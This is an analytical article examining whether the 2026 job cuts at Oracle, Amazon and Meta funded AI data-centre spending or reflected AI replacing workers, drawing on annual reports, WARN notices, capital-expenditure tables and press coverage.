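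A fairer comparison is between the savings and depreciation, the yearly charge against profit. If 65% of the $725 billion goes on equipment that lasts six years and 35% on buildings that last 25, roughly following Alphabet's figures, depreciation would rise by about $89 billion a year. Savings of $12.5 billion to $20 billion would offset 14% to 23% of that, before counting electricity and interest. Job cuts are therefore much more useful for protecting profit margins than the 2% to 3% figure suggests. Each new year of spending adds more depreciation, so the same savings offset a smaller share of it, which gives companies a reason to keep cutting.

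Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, claimed about as much when she said a leaner company would "help to offset" its investments. It is less clear that the savings raised Meta's profits. Some analysts noticed that the company left its forecast of total expenses for 2026 unchanged after announcing the layoffs. In July it raised the lower end of the forecast to cover legal charges, making the range $165 billion to $169 billion. These forecasts fit Mahaney's expectation that Meta would spend the savings.

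The savings also look larger next to the cash that companies have left after investing. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta fell to $62.4 billion in the year to September, from $209.1 billion a year earlier. An extra $12.5 billion to $20 billion would equal 20% to 32% of the lower figure. Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow in the third quarter. Meta's was minus $2.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). If Meta was already saving Mahaney's $3 billion a year in full and in cash, its shortfall would have been about a third larger without the layoffs. The same reasoning applies more strongly to Oracle, whose free cash flow analysts expect to remain negative for three financial years.

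Companies can also cut payroll quickly. Invezz argues that salaries are the only cost they can reduce fast enough to offset part of the building programme. Alphabet, for example, had committed to $924 billion of future purchases at the end of September, and could hardly cancel many of them at short notice. But companies can also free up cash by suspending share buybacks, without dismissing anyone. Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter, although it had done so a year earlier.

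Layoffs may help companies partly by reassuring investors. Shares in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October, partly because of worries about AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Investors' questions about efficiency on earnings calls have tripled in two years, according to IEEE ComSoc. A company facing such questions might cut jobs to show restraint even if the savings are small. Investors' reactions to layoffs have been mixed. Meta's shares rose strongly during its cuts of 2022 and 2023 but slipped on the day it announced its 2026 layoffs.

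Among the largest firms, those with the biggest cash shortfalls did not cut the most jobs, which suggests that a shortage of cash was not driving the cuts. Alphabet's third-quarter shortfall was more than four times Meta's, yet Lair put its job cuts at only about 1,500 in May, compared with Meta's 8,000. Microsoft generated almost $183 billion of cash from its operations in its latest financial year and still offered buyouts to thousands of employees. These companies could have paid for their data centres without the layoffs by borrowing slightly more or building slightly less. For them, cutting jobs to fund AI is a choice about where to spend money, while Oracle has less choice.

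## Oracle: 21,000 fewer employees and a cash shortfall

Oracle's headcount fell by about 21,000, or 13%, in fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 May 2026. That year, its capital expenditure exceeded the cash from its operations by $23.7 billion. The company is borrowing heavily to build data centres for AI developers such as OpenAI. OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra at an Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, according to 龙玥's *甲骨文电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on Oracle's September earnings call. The need for cash is the obvious explanation for the job cuts, but Oracle has also told investors that AI has already reduced its workforce, so replacement by AI deserves serious consideration too.

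### A restructuring plan that grew from $1.6 billion to $2.8 billion

The cuts are part of the Fiscal 2026 Oracle Restructuring Plan, which Oracle mentioned in its quarterly report for June to August 2025. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) put the plan's expected cost at up to $1.6 billion, mostly for severance. Oracle had charged about $826 million of that against its profits by the end of November 2025. It charged only $156 million more between December and February but raised its estimate for the whole plan by $500 million, according to CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth*.

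A large round of layoffs followed on 31 March. Открытые системы's *Oracle закладывает дальнейший рост расходов на реструктуризацию* (2026), a Russian trade report, says the layoffs affected staff in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and Uruguay. Oracle published no total, and outside estimates reached 30,000.

Oracle's restructuring charges suggest that almost half of the fiscal year's layoffs took place in 2025, although a company can record charges before it dismisses people. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it published on 22 June, shows charges of $1,779 million for the full year. Oracle had recorded $982 million of that by the end of February, which leaves about $800 million for March to May, nearly the same as for June to November 2025.

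More cuts came after the annual report. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs* described a report that some teams would lose a double-digit percentage of their staff. On 11 September, Oracle added about $700 million to the plan, for a total of $2.8 billion. The added money was for cuts the company had not yet made (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts*). Those cuts began on Monday, 14 September, when employees received emails telling them it was their last working day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*).

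*Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* (Hale, 2026) reported that Oracle did not disclose the size of the September round and continued to hire for AI and data-centre roles. The extra $700 million gives a rough estimate of the round's size. Restructuring charges in fiscal 2026 came to about $85,000 per net job lost, and at that rate $700 million would pay for about 8,000 more cuts. If Oracle dismissed 30,000 people, each dismissal cost only about $59,000, and the same money would pay for about 12,000. Either figure could be well off because severance differs so much between countries. Some of these cuts may also take months, because about two-thirds of Oracle's employees work outside the United States, often under laws that set a timetable for layoffs.

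### Which jobs disappeared

The table compares the staff figures in the 2026 annual report with those in Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2025). Oracle rounds its staff figures to the nearest thousand.

| Employees | 31 May 2025 | 31 May 2026 | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 | −14% |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 | −8% |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 | −19% |
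| Cloud and software | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 | −10% |
| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 | −8% |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | −33% |
| **Total** | **162,000** | **141,000** | **−21,000** | **−13%** |
| In the United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | −9,000 | −16% |
| Abroad | 104,000 | 92,000 | −12,000 | −12% |

About 9,000 of the lost jobs, or 43%, were American, though because of rounding the true number could be anywhere from 8,000 to 10,000. American employees made up 36% of the workforce at the start of the year, so they lost somewhat more than their share. Most of the reduction happened abroad, and counting all of it as American would more than double the US figure.

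Research and sales account for 13,000 of the 21,000 jobs. Apart from hardware, where rounding makes the percentage almost meaningless, sales and marketing shrank fastest. This fits the change in what Oracle sells. Its revenue from new software licences fell 9% during the year, while revenue from cloud infrastructure, the computing power it rents out, rose 77%. Oracle probably needs fewer salespeople for a few very large contracts with AI companies than for thousands of software licences.

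Oracle ended the year with 14% fewer people in research and development, yet it spent 4% more on the department, $10.3 billion. Employee costs there, including share-based pay, rose by $234 million. Timing must be part of the reason, since people dismissed at the end of March had been on the payroll for ten of the twelve months. Oracle may also have been reorganising the department by hiring more expensive engineers while dismissing cheaper ones. If so, it did not fill the new jobs mainly with existing staff, since the share of vacancies above entry level that it filled internally fell from 29% to 20%.

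Oracle's headcount fell 13%, a large reduction for a company whose revenue grew 17%. Stanciuc writes that no large technology company has made deeper cuts in a single year, but Meta's reported headcount fell 22% in 2023.

### How Oracle covered the shortfall

Oracle's capital expenditure rose 162% in fiscal 2026, from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion. In March, Oracle (2026) was still forecasting $50 billion. Free cash flow fell from close to zero to minus $23.7 billion, even though cash from operations grew by more than half. The next table shows where the money came from and where it went, in billions of dollars.

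| Cash in, fiscal 2026 | | Cash out, fiscal 2026 | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 32.0 | Capital expenditure | 55.7 |
| New notes (long-term debt) | 42.7 | Dividends | 5.8 |
| Preferred shares | 5.0 | Scheduled debt repayments | 5.0 |
| Sale of investments | 4.9 | Other | 2.1 |
| Other | 4.6 | | |
| **Total** | **89.2** | **Total** | **68.6** |

Oracle raised about twice as much from investors as it needed to cover the shortfall, and its cash and marketable securities grew from $11.2 billion to $31.9 billion. It was therefore preparing for a much more expensive year when it laid people off in the spring, rather than about to run out of money.

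For fiscal 2027, Oracle plans capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion. It expects a net cash outlay of no more than $70 billion, according to 龙玥. The difference probably comes from customers, some of whom pay in advance for AI chips or supply the chips themselves. In June, Oracle (2026) valued these arrangements at $75 billion across its large AI contracts. It also said it would raise about $40 billion more from investors during the year.

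Oracle's capital expenditure rose to $28.5 billion in June to August 2026, the latest quarter reported, from $8.5 billion a year earlier. Oracle (2026) reported $23 billion of cash from operations for the quarter, almost three-quarters of the total for the whole previous year, but free cash flow was still about minus $5 billion. The company also completed a sale of $20 billion of new shares during the quarter.

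Borrowing has also become more expensive for Oracle. It sold $18 billion of notes in September 2025 and $25 billion in February 2026, judging by the notes' maturity dates. The 40-year notes from September pay 6.1% a year, and those from February pay 6.85%. Some of that increase may reflect interest rates in general. But lenders have reason to be careful, since Oracle owes $125 billion and has less cash and a lower credit rating than its big cloud rivals, according to 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage.

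Cutting back on construction would be difficult because Oracle has already sold much of the capacity. At the end of August it had $664 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, and it expects to earn only about half of that within three years. If one of its largest customers could not pay, Oracle would be left with data centres and leases it might struggle to fill, a risk it acknowledges in its annual report.

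### What the job cuts save

Analysts at the bank TD Cowen estimated that the job cuts would save $8 billion to $10 billion a year, according to Stanciuc. That is $380,000 to $475,000 for each of the 21,000 jobs, more than Mahaney's estimate for Meta's highly paid staff. More than half of Oracle's lost jobs were outside the United States, so the estimate looks too high. It would be more plausible for 30,000 dismissals, at $267,000 to $333,000 each, but the pay of the people Oracle hired would then reduce the total savings.

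Oracle's accounts suggest a lower figure. Research, sales, services and administration together cost about $24.5 billion in fiscal 2026, including share-based pay. They employed about 121,500 people, taking the average of the figures for the start and end of the year. This works out at roughly $200,000 per person:

21,000 × $200,000 = $4.2 billion a year

The $24.5 billion also includes computers, marketing campaigns and outside contractors, so average pay is lower than $200,000, but the people who left may have earned more than average. A saving of $4 billion to $5 billion a year seems the most reasonable estimate.

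The table shows how far each estimate would go.

| Compared with | Saving of $4.2 billion | Saving of $8–10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cash shortfall, fiscal 2026 ($23.7 billion) | 18% | 34–42% |
| Capital expenditure, fiscal 2026 ($55.7 billion) | 8% | 14–18% |
| Net cash outlay planned for fiscal 2027 ($70 billion) | 6% | 11–14% |
| Total capital expenditure planned for fiscal 2027 ($90–95 billion) | 4–5% | 8–11% |

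Even on TD Cowen's figures, most of the shortfall would remain. On the lower estimate, a year of savings would pay for about two weeks of capital expenditure at the June-to-August rate. Severance also offsets some of the early savings, since the $1.8 billion of restructuring charges equals about five months of savings.

The savings look much more useful when compared with interest. Oracle's $43 billion of new notes carry an average rate of about 5.6%, which costs roughly $2.4 billion a year. A saving of $4.2 billion would more than cover that, and at the same rate it could pay the interest on about $75 billion of debt. It would not repay the debt, and the chips will wear out long before the 40-year notes fall due. The best argument that job cuts help fund Oracle's data centres is probably that they make it easier for the company to carry the debt, since the cuts can't pay for the data centres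 themselves.

### The sentence about AI in the annual report

In the risk section of its annual report, Oracle warns shareholders that restructuring can cause disruption. It says it adjusts its workforce in response to management changes, product changes, performance issues, changes in strategy, acquisitions and other considerations. It adds that "the adoption and deployment of AI technologies across our operations have resulted" in workforce reductions and may continue to do so. The same passage in the 2025 report lists almost the same reasons but doesn't mention AI.

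Oracle used the past tense to tell investors that this had already happened, whereas companies often warn only that something might happen. A false statement of that kind could expose Oracle to lawsuits, so it is better evidence than an executive's remark in an interview.

Oracle's filing attributes some job reductions to AI but doesn't say how many, and its wording would be accurate for 300 jobs or 15,000. The sentence about AI begins with "In addition" and comes after the restructuring plan and the other reasons for changing the workforce. Companies have a legal incentive to list any risk that might matter later, so a small number of cuts could have justified including it. *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI* (Stan, 2026) therefore goes too far in presenting AI adoption as the filing's explanation for the job losses.

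The annual report gives a different main reason in its explanation of the restructuring costs. Oracle says most of the plan's measures served its "continued emphasis" on developing and selling cloud products. It also says it reinvested some of the savings in its cloud business, including its newer cloud infrastructure. The passage describes the plan mainly as a reorganisation and partly as a source of funding, and doesn't mention AI.

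Oracle linked the plan to AI more directly in September. 界面's *甲骨文重组计划成本上限增至28亿美元，将进一步推进AI应用* (2026), a Chinese news report on the 11 September filing, lists the plan's aims as strategic changes and greater efficiency, including the use of AI in some functions and operations. Employees seem to have received a vaguer explanation. The September emails attributed the job losses to a review of business needs and a broader organisational change, and Открытые системы found similar wording in the March emails.

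### Replacement, Cerner and funding

The services division, whose staff install Oracle's software and help customers use it, offers the most interesting evidence that AI replaced workers. Its revenue rose 10% in fiscal 2026 while its headcount fell 8%, so revenue per employee rose considerably. Spending on outside contractors increased by $37 million, which would pay for a few hundred people but not 3,000. AI taking over some of the work could explain the higher revenue per employee, but so could higher prices or a better mix of projects.

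Mike Sicilia, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told analysts in September that installing complex healthcare software now took less than ten months in some cases, down from several dozen. He also said Oracle would introduce an AI tool for such work in October. If the tool performs as he described, Oracle will need fewer people for each installation. But the March and September layoffs both came before the tool was due to go on sale, so any cuts that relied on it were made in anticipation of its release.

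The other staff figures aren't clear evidence that AI replaced workers. Administration, which includes finance and human resources, shrank by only about 8%, but because the figures are rounded, the true decline could be anywhere from almost nothing to 16%. Research lost 7,000 people. AI coding tools may well have made some of those jobs unnecessary, but Oracle has not published figures on how much of the work AI now does. A story that AI replaced 47 database administrators at Oracle is unconfirmed, and they would account for about 0.2% of the reduction.

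Some of the cuts may have more to do with Cerner, the medical-records company that Oracle bought in 2022. In *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, Millward (2026) examined dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who said they had lost their jobs in September, and found Cerner among the affected businesses. Oracle is replacing Cerner's hospital system with a new one built around AI agents, and may no longer need the people who maintained the old system. Cutting their jobs would be reorganisation, and would also fit product changes and acquisitions, two of the reasons given in the annual report.

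Cuts at Cerner don't account for the whole reduction. Millward also found cuts at NetSuite, which sells business software to smaller companies, and in cloud infrastructure, Oracle's fastest-growing business. Cerner's share of the 21,000 is unknown because LinkedIn posts show which teams lost people but not how many, and Oracle doesn't publish a separate headcount for its health business.

The need for funding fits the breadth of the cuts better, because every division shrank, including those with growing revenue. The timing fits too, since Oracle increased the plan's cost estimate in March, a month after it began a programme to raise up to $50 billion from investors, and again the day after reporting another quarter of negative free cash flow. Oracle warns in its annual report that spending on data centres could force it to "reduce, delay or reprioritize other investments", although it doesn't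 mention payroll there.

But Oracle had a choice about where to save. It almost stopped buying back its own shares, spending $95 million on them in fiscal 2026, down from $600 million the year before. It kept its dividend, which cost $5.8 billion, more than the job cuts are likely to save in a year.

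## Amazon: 16,000 corporate jobs and a disputed reason

On 28 January 2026, Amazon announced about 16,000 corporate job cuts, three months after announcing 14,000. *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (Nickelsburg, 2026) reports that the two rounds together are the largest layoff in the company's history. Oracle told investors that AI had already reduced its workforce, but Amazon has mostly denied that AI caused its own cuts. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AI to shrink the corporate workforce eventually, but attributes the layoffs to too many layers of management.

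### 57,000 corporate cuts and several small rounds

Amazon cut about 27,000 corporate jobs between late 2022 and early 2023. It announced 18,000 of them in January 2023, mostly in human resources and the stores division, which runs its retail business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon layoffs to hit 18,000 people* (2023). The table lists the main rounds since then.

| Date | Corporate jobs cut | Areas affected |
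|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to March 2023 | 27,000 | Human resources, stores and others |
| 28 October 2025 | 14,000 | Engineering and recruiting hit hardest |
| 28 January 2026 | 16,000 | Mainly product and engineering, judging by Washington state |
| Early October 2026 | Hundreds, up to about 1,000 | Customer service, support for sellers, retail engineering |
| Late October 2026 | About 250 | Devices and services |
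| 1 December 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business, human resources |

Bishop (2026) reported the early October round in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*. On the December cuts, EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) cites Reuters, which put the number below 1,000, and the Seattle news site GeekWire, which put it at a few hundred.

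Amazon doesn't publish a running total of its job cuts. Free Press Journal's *How Many Employees Has Amazon Laid Off This Year?* (2026) counted roughly 17,250 by late October by adding cuts of 16,000, 1,000 and 250. That figure excludes another round of fewer than 1,000 mentioned in the same article, as well as the later cuts in December. The total for the year is probably between 17,500 and 19,000, nearly all of it from January.

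The 30,000 job cuts of October and January equal about 9% of Amazon's corporate workforce, which numbered roughly 350,000 in 2025, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*. They equal 2% of its worldwide workforce, which was approximately 1.5 million in June 2025, according to CBS News' *Amazon CEO says AI agents will soon reduce company's corporate workforce*. More than a million of those employees work outside the corporate offices, most of them in warehouses, so warehouse hiring in a busy season can hide a large corporate layoff in Amazon's total headcount.

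The corporate figures also exclude store workers. In January, Amazon decided to close all its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores. In a notice to Virginia officials, Amazon (2026) listed 691 jobs at five sites there, 667 of them held by people who served customers or prepared food. These job losses came from the store closures and had little to do with AI or management layers.

### What Amazon has said about AI

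Jassy set out his expectations in a memo that Amazon published on 17 June 2025. Amazon published a letter from Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, with the October 2025 cuts, and another from her in January (Amazon, 2026). CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters* has the fullest version of what Jassy told investors between the two letters.

| Date | Source | On AI | Other reasons |
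|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | Jassy, memo | Efficiency gains should reduce the corporate workforce "in the next few years" | None; no layoff announced |
| 28 October 2025 | Galetti, letter | AI lets companies innovate faster, so Amazon must be leaner | Layers, bureaucracy, moving resources to its "biggest bets" |
| Late October 2025 | Jassy, earnings call | "not even really AI driven — not right now, at least" | "It's culture"; also "not really financially driven" |
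| January 2026 | Jassy, interview in Davos | Amazon is not replacing laid-off workers with AI | Over-hiring in the pandemic, too many layers |
| 28 January 2026 | Galetti, letter | No mention | Layers, ownership, bureaucracy |
| December 2026 | Brad Glasser, spokesman | No mention in the quoted statement | Team structure |

There is little evidence that Amazon denied in December that AI caused the cuts. Grace L. (2026), in *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*, writes that the company insisted AI had nothing to do with them, but quotes no such statement. Glasser's statement, which also appears in KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026), concerns only team structure. EconoTimes reports more cautiously that Amazon has not said AI directly caused the cuts.

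Grace L. also reports that Amazon called the December layoffs part of cuts it had already announced, but Amazon was probably explaining a different set of layoffs. KIRO 7 gives that explanation right after describing a November notice of 95 layoffs in Washington state, and Bishop (2026), in *Filing*, reported a month earlier that Amazon had said the same about that notice. The supposed December denial may likewise be a summary of the company's older position.

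Most of these statements can be true together. Jassy's memo was a forecast, and his October remark was limited to "right now". He ruled out a financial motive and the replacement of workers by AI, but not cuts made in anticipation of AI. Galetti's October letter gave AI as a reason for Amazon to move faster, which could be true even if AI hadn't taken over anyone's job. Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) therefore somewhat overstates the letter by saying it called the cuts a response to automation.

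The January cuts do seem to have had something to do with AI. Galetti wrote that month that some teams were only now completing the changes that others had finished in October. The 16,000 cuts were therefore part of a programme that she had justified partly by AI three months earlier, although she no longer mentioned it in January. Her October reference to moving resources towards the company's biggest bets also seems at odds with Jassy's statement that the cuts weren't really financial, although a company can move money between projects without being short of it.

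Jassy's forecast will become harder to reconcile with the denials as time passes. If AI is going to reduce the corporate workforce within a few years of June 2025, some jobs must eventually go because of it, and Amazon has not identified any in its statements about the layoffs. The company could still fulfil the forecast without AI-related layoffs by not replacing everyone who leaves.

Amazon sells AI tools to other businesses and could present its own layoffs as proof that they work. This gives it some commercial reason to exaggerate AI's role, which makes its denials slightly more believable. But it also has a reason to play down AI's role, because it needs its remaining engineers to use those tools willingly, and they are less likely to do so if they expect to lose their jobs as a result.

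### Whether Amazon was cutting layers of management

Amazon's headcount roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, according to Nickelsburg. Most employees work in warehouses, so that figure is a poor measure of how many managers accumulated in the offices. Jassy gave more anecdotal evidence in Davos, where he complained of "the pre-meeting for the pre-meeting for the meeting" and of people who no longer made recommendations because others would make the decision three meetings later.

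The job titles in Amazon's WARN notices are a better test. The October 2025 notice in Washington state covered 2,303 people. GeekWire found that more than 600 (at least 26%) were software development engineers and more than 500 (at least 22%) had manager-level titles. The remaining half or so included recruiters, marketing staff and lawyers.

Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, rounds the managers' share to 20% and argues that a plan to remove layers should not hit so many people who manage nobody. But managers are always a minority, so the useful comparison is with their share of the workforce. Everyone except the chief executive reports to a manager. If each manager has five direct reports, about one employee in five is a manager, and if each has eight, about one in eight:

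5 reports per manager: 1 ÷ 5 = 20% of staff are managers

8 reports per manager: 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5% of staff are managers

If Amazon's managers had eight reports on average, their share of the cuts was almost twice their share of the workforce. With only five reports each, the two shares would be nearly equal, with managers hit slightly harder. Job titles also overstate the number of people who manage staff, since a product manager may have no reports. The October notice is consistent with Amazon's explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the count of 500 managers first makes it appear.

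The January notice covered another 2,198 people in Washington. According to GeekWire, more than half worked in product and engineering, and software developers were again the largest group. The list also included many people with the title "Manager III" or "Senior Manager" in software and product teams, which GeekWire took as a sign that Amazon was removing layers of oversight. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) also described the round as aimed at managers.

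Other titles in the January notice don't fit that description. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* found hundreds of software engineers at levels I, II and III. Level I engineers are junior employees who manage no one, so dismissing them removes no layer of management. Amazon also cut directors of finance, software development and research science, and dozens of assistants, some of whom may have lost their jobs because the managers they supported did. A smaller notice in August covered 121 jobs, from entry-level engineers to a vice president of legal, according to Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs in Washington*.

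More engineers than managers therefore lost their jobs. Whether engineers lost more than their share is uncertain, because the notices list only the people who were cut. The notices also cover just 4,501 of the 30,000 cuts, or 15%. Washington's share of the cuts seems roughly proportional to its share of staff, since GeekWire puts Amazon's corporate workforce in the Seattle region at more than 50,000, about 14% of its corporate total. Offices elsewhere may still have lost a different mix of jobs.

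Amazon was laying off about 2,200 corporate employees and 400 shop workers in Washington that January, far fewer than Challenger recorded for the state. This supports the suspicion that Challenger counted Amazon's worldwide cuts in Washington, where the company has its headquarters.

### Over-hiring, recruiters and the economy

Arne Knudson, a former software development manager who spent 18 years at Amazon, disputes that the company was still correcting its pandemic hiring. He told Gergely that Amazon would not have kept surplus staff for three extra years and had already laid them off in 2022. Gergely adds that other technology companies were cutting managers in 2023, and that Amazon, which was making large cuts of its own that year, is unlikely to have missed the trend. These are good objections to a claim that Amazon had thousands of idle employees, but they are less effective against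 Jassy's claim about layers, because a company can dismiss 27,000 people and keep much the same hierarchy.

Matt McClain, whom Amazon laid off in October 2025, gives a more convincing version of the over-hiring account. Amazon hired him in 2020 to help predict how many employees it would need. He told Nickelsburg that the company "hired what we needed at the time" and that demand for recruiters fell sharply once growth slowed. His account explains better than management layers or AI why recruiting was among the areas hit hardest that October. It also makes a continued hiring slowdown likely, as Knudson suspected when he read that human resources would lose staff.

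McClain's explanation works less well for engineers, whom Amazon needs for its growing cloud business. It also doesn't rule out AI, which McClain saw as "a forcing mechanism" because managers expected teams to use it to become more efficient.

Gergely's preferred explanation is that Amazon expected shoppers to spend less and cut costs early. Amazon was well placed to notice a slowdown, and its delivery partner UPS was also cutting tens of thousands of jobs. But Amazon's revenue rose 12% in 2025, to $716.9 billion, and the January cuts fell mainly on product and engineering rather than on retail support. A retail slowdown would better explain the October and December 2026 rounds, which were concentrated in the stores division but far smaller.

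### How much work AI had taken over

Amazon was pushing its employees to use AI. Two senior employees told Nickelsburg that managers expected them to use it to make up for colleagues who had left. Screenshots showed a dashboard that managers allegedly used to track how often each person used AI tools. Both employees expected their usage to count in performance reviews, but an Amazon spokesperson denied that the company considers AI usage in evaluations.

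A machine-learning engineer, identified by her middle name, Marie, described similar pressure in KUOW's *Amazon cuts over 2,300 jobs in Washington*. She said employees had to try AI even for problems where it helped little, "because it looks good or sounds good". She was not a neutral witness, since she was circulating an open letter calling for a more responsible introduction of AI, but a September 2026 memo from Amazon to its engineers fits her account. In it, the company told them to use AI to solve customers' problems instead of chasing usage numbers. It warned that adoption rates and the volume of use do not necessarily indicate productivity, according to Free Press Journal. Engineers who didn't learn the technology still risked being left behind.

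High usage is therefore poor evidence that AI had replaced anyone. The two senior employees said their teams shrank first and managers then expected AI to fill the gap. The managers were anticipating what AI could do, or perhaps just demanding that fewer people do the same work. One security engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said he worked 80 hours a week instead of 40 between the October and January rounds, and then lost his job. He told Halverson, in *Amazon cuts thousands of jobs, leaving workers feeling 'expendable'*, that AI makes people more efficient "but it doesn't replace what we do". He expected the company to regret some of the cuts and start hiring again.

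A software engineer who still worked at Amazon was more worried. She told Halverson that AI helped with repetitive tasks and could speed up her work when she didn't have to correct it. She believed that employees were training the AI models that would allow Amazon to dismiss them. Like the worker quoted by The Irish Times, she was describing what she expected to happen. The help she got from AI falls well short of doing an engineer's whole job.

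Knudson, who studied AI and worked on it at Amazon, also doubted that the technology was accurate enough in 2025 to replace 30,000 people. He worried mainly about the damage mistakes could cause, such as an outage across a whole AWS region. He conceded that he might be wrong. His judgement applies to the tools available when Amazon planned its two big rounds of cuts, so it is weaker evidence about the cuts a year later.

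AI is most plausibly a replacement for workers in the early October 2026 round, which included customer service and seller support. Jassy had written in June 2025 that Amazon had rebuilt its customer-service chatbot with generative AI, and almost half a million sellers were already using AI tools to create product pages. If those systems now handle questions that employees used to answer, Amazon may have cut some of the jobs for that reason. But Amazon has not linked the cuts to the chatbot, and the round included at most about 1,000 jobs.

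### Whether the cuts pay for data centres

Amazon's first forecast for 2026 capital expenditure was about $200 billion, compared with a forecast of a little over $125 billion for 2025.

Gergely estimated that the 14,000 cuts of October 2025 would save $2 billion to $4 billion a year. At the same rate per person, the two rounds together would save:

30,000 ÷ 14,000 × $2 billion = $4.3 billion a year

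30,000 ÷ 14,000 × $4 billion = $8.6 billion a year

The savings equal 2% to 4% of $200 billion, or 6% to 11% of the increase over 2025. They would not pay for Project Rainier, a group of AI data centres that cost Amazon $11 billion. They are also small for a company whose quarterly profit had just reached about $21 billion.

The timing also suggests that Amazon did not cut jobs mainly to fund AI spending. By Gergely's figures, Amazon had $93 billion in reserve and free cash flow of about $32 billion in autumn 2025, so it could have built several more projects of Rainier's size without dismissing anyone. By the third quarter of 2026, its free cash flow was no longer positive, yet the layoffs that followed were small. Amazon may have cut early because it knew how much it was about to spend. Even so, Jassy's statement that the October layoffs were "not really financially driven" is easier to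 believe than a similar statement from Oracle would be.

### Where Amazon is still hiring

In both letters, Galetti promised more hiring in "strategic areas" without naming them. These may include AI, since Jassy wrote in his memo that he expected people who help build and improve Amazon's AI to do well. Amazon has moved jobs towards AI before. According to Gergely, it cut hundreds of people from its Alexa voice assistant team in November 2023 while shifting the product towards generative AI.

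The layoffs also affected staff working on AI. In his memo, Jassy praised Lens, which lets shoppers search with a photograph, as an example of Amazon's progress in AI. Four months later, a scientist who had helped build Lens wrote on LinkedIn that the layoffs had "deeply affected" her visual-search organisation, CRN reported.

Galetti described the October cuts as an overall reduction of 14,000 after hiring in some areas, but in January she said only that the cuts would affect about 16,000 roles while hiring continued. The January figure therefore does not measure how much the corporate workforce shrank. Amazon also gave most affected US employees 90 days to find another job inside the company.

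## Meta: 8,000 jobs cut as data-centre spending rises

Meta's management openly gave a financial reason for its layoffs, unlike Amazon's chief executive, who denied that Amazon's had one. On 23 April 2026, Meta's head of human resources, Janelle Gale, told staff in a memo that the company would lay off 10% of them to run more efficiently and "to allow us to offset the other investments we're making". OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the memo. Gale didn't name the investments, as People Matters pointed out, but AI infrastructure is by far the largest. Reuters later found that executives had also been planning for AI to take over much of their employees' work, so Meta made the cuts partly in anticipation of that and partly to fund its investments.

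### Layoffs, transfers and a French buyout

Meta cut about 1,500 jobs in its virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, in January. On 20 May it laid off about 8,000 people. Dayanand counted 10,400 job cuts at Meta in the first half of the year, which leaves about 900 from smaller rounds.

Two days before the May layoffs, Gale announced that 7,000 other employees would move to AI-related jobs in a "flatter" organisation with "smaller teams" (Bloomberg, *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts*, 2026). Almost a fifth of the workforce therefore lost or changed jobs within a few days. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists four new groups, including Applied AI Engineering and one that tracks how well Meta's internal AI agents perform.

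Employees in Applied AI Engineering wrote software problems for training AI models, and some complained that the work was repetitive, according to TechSpot. Gergely writes that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to such work, on top of the layoffs. Some teams struggled after losing people who knew critical systems.

After the May layoffs, Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. In June he also admitted mistakes in the overhaul (Gupta, 2026, *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026*). In November, Meta was preparing a voluntary buyout for about 100 people in France, a third of its staff there, according to Erculisse (2026) in *Meta licencie un tiers de ses emplois en France*. Employees would choose whether to leave, although the headline calls this a layoff, and a buyout of that size is consistent with what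 Zuckerberg told staff. Reality Labs may face further cuts, since Meta said in October that it would move investment from there into AI (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

Twenty-six employees have sued Meta, alleging that it used AI to choose whom to lay off and that people on medical, parental or family leave were hit hardest, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*. Even if they are right, this would not show that AI was the reason Meta cut the jobs.

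### Headcount and capital expenditure

The table combines figures from Meta's quarterly results (Meta, 2025; Meta, 2026). Meta published the forecasts with each set of results.

| End of quarter | Headcount | Capital expenditure in the quarter | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 78,450 | $19.4 billion | – |
| December 2025 | 78,865 | $22.1 billion | $115–135 billion |
| March 2026 | 77,986 | $19.8 billion | $125–145 billion |
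| June 2026 | 75,472 | $31.1 billion | $130–145 billion |

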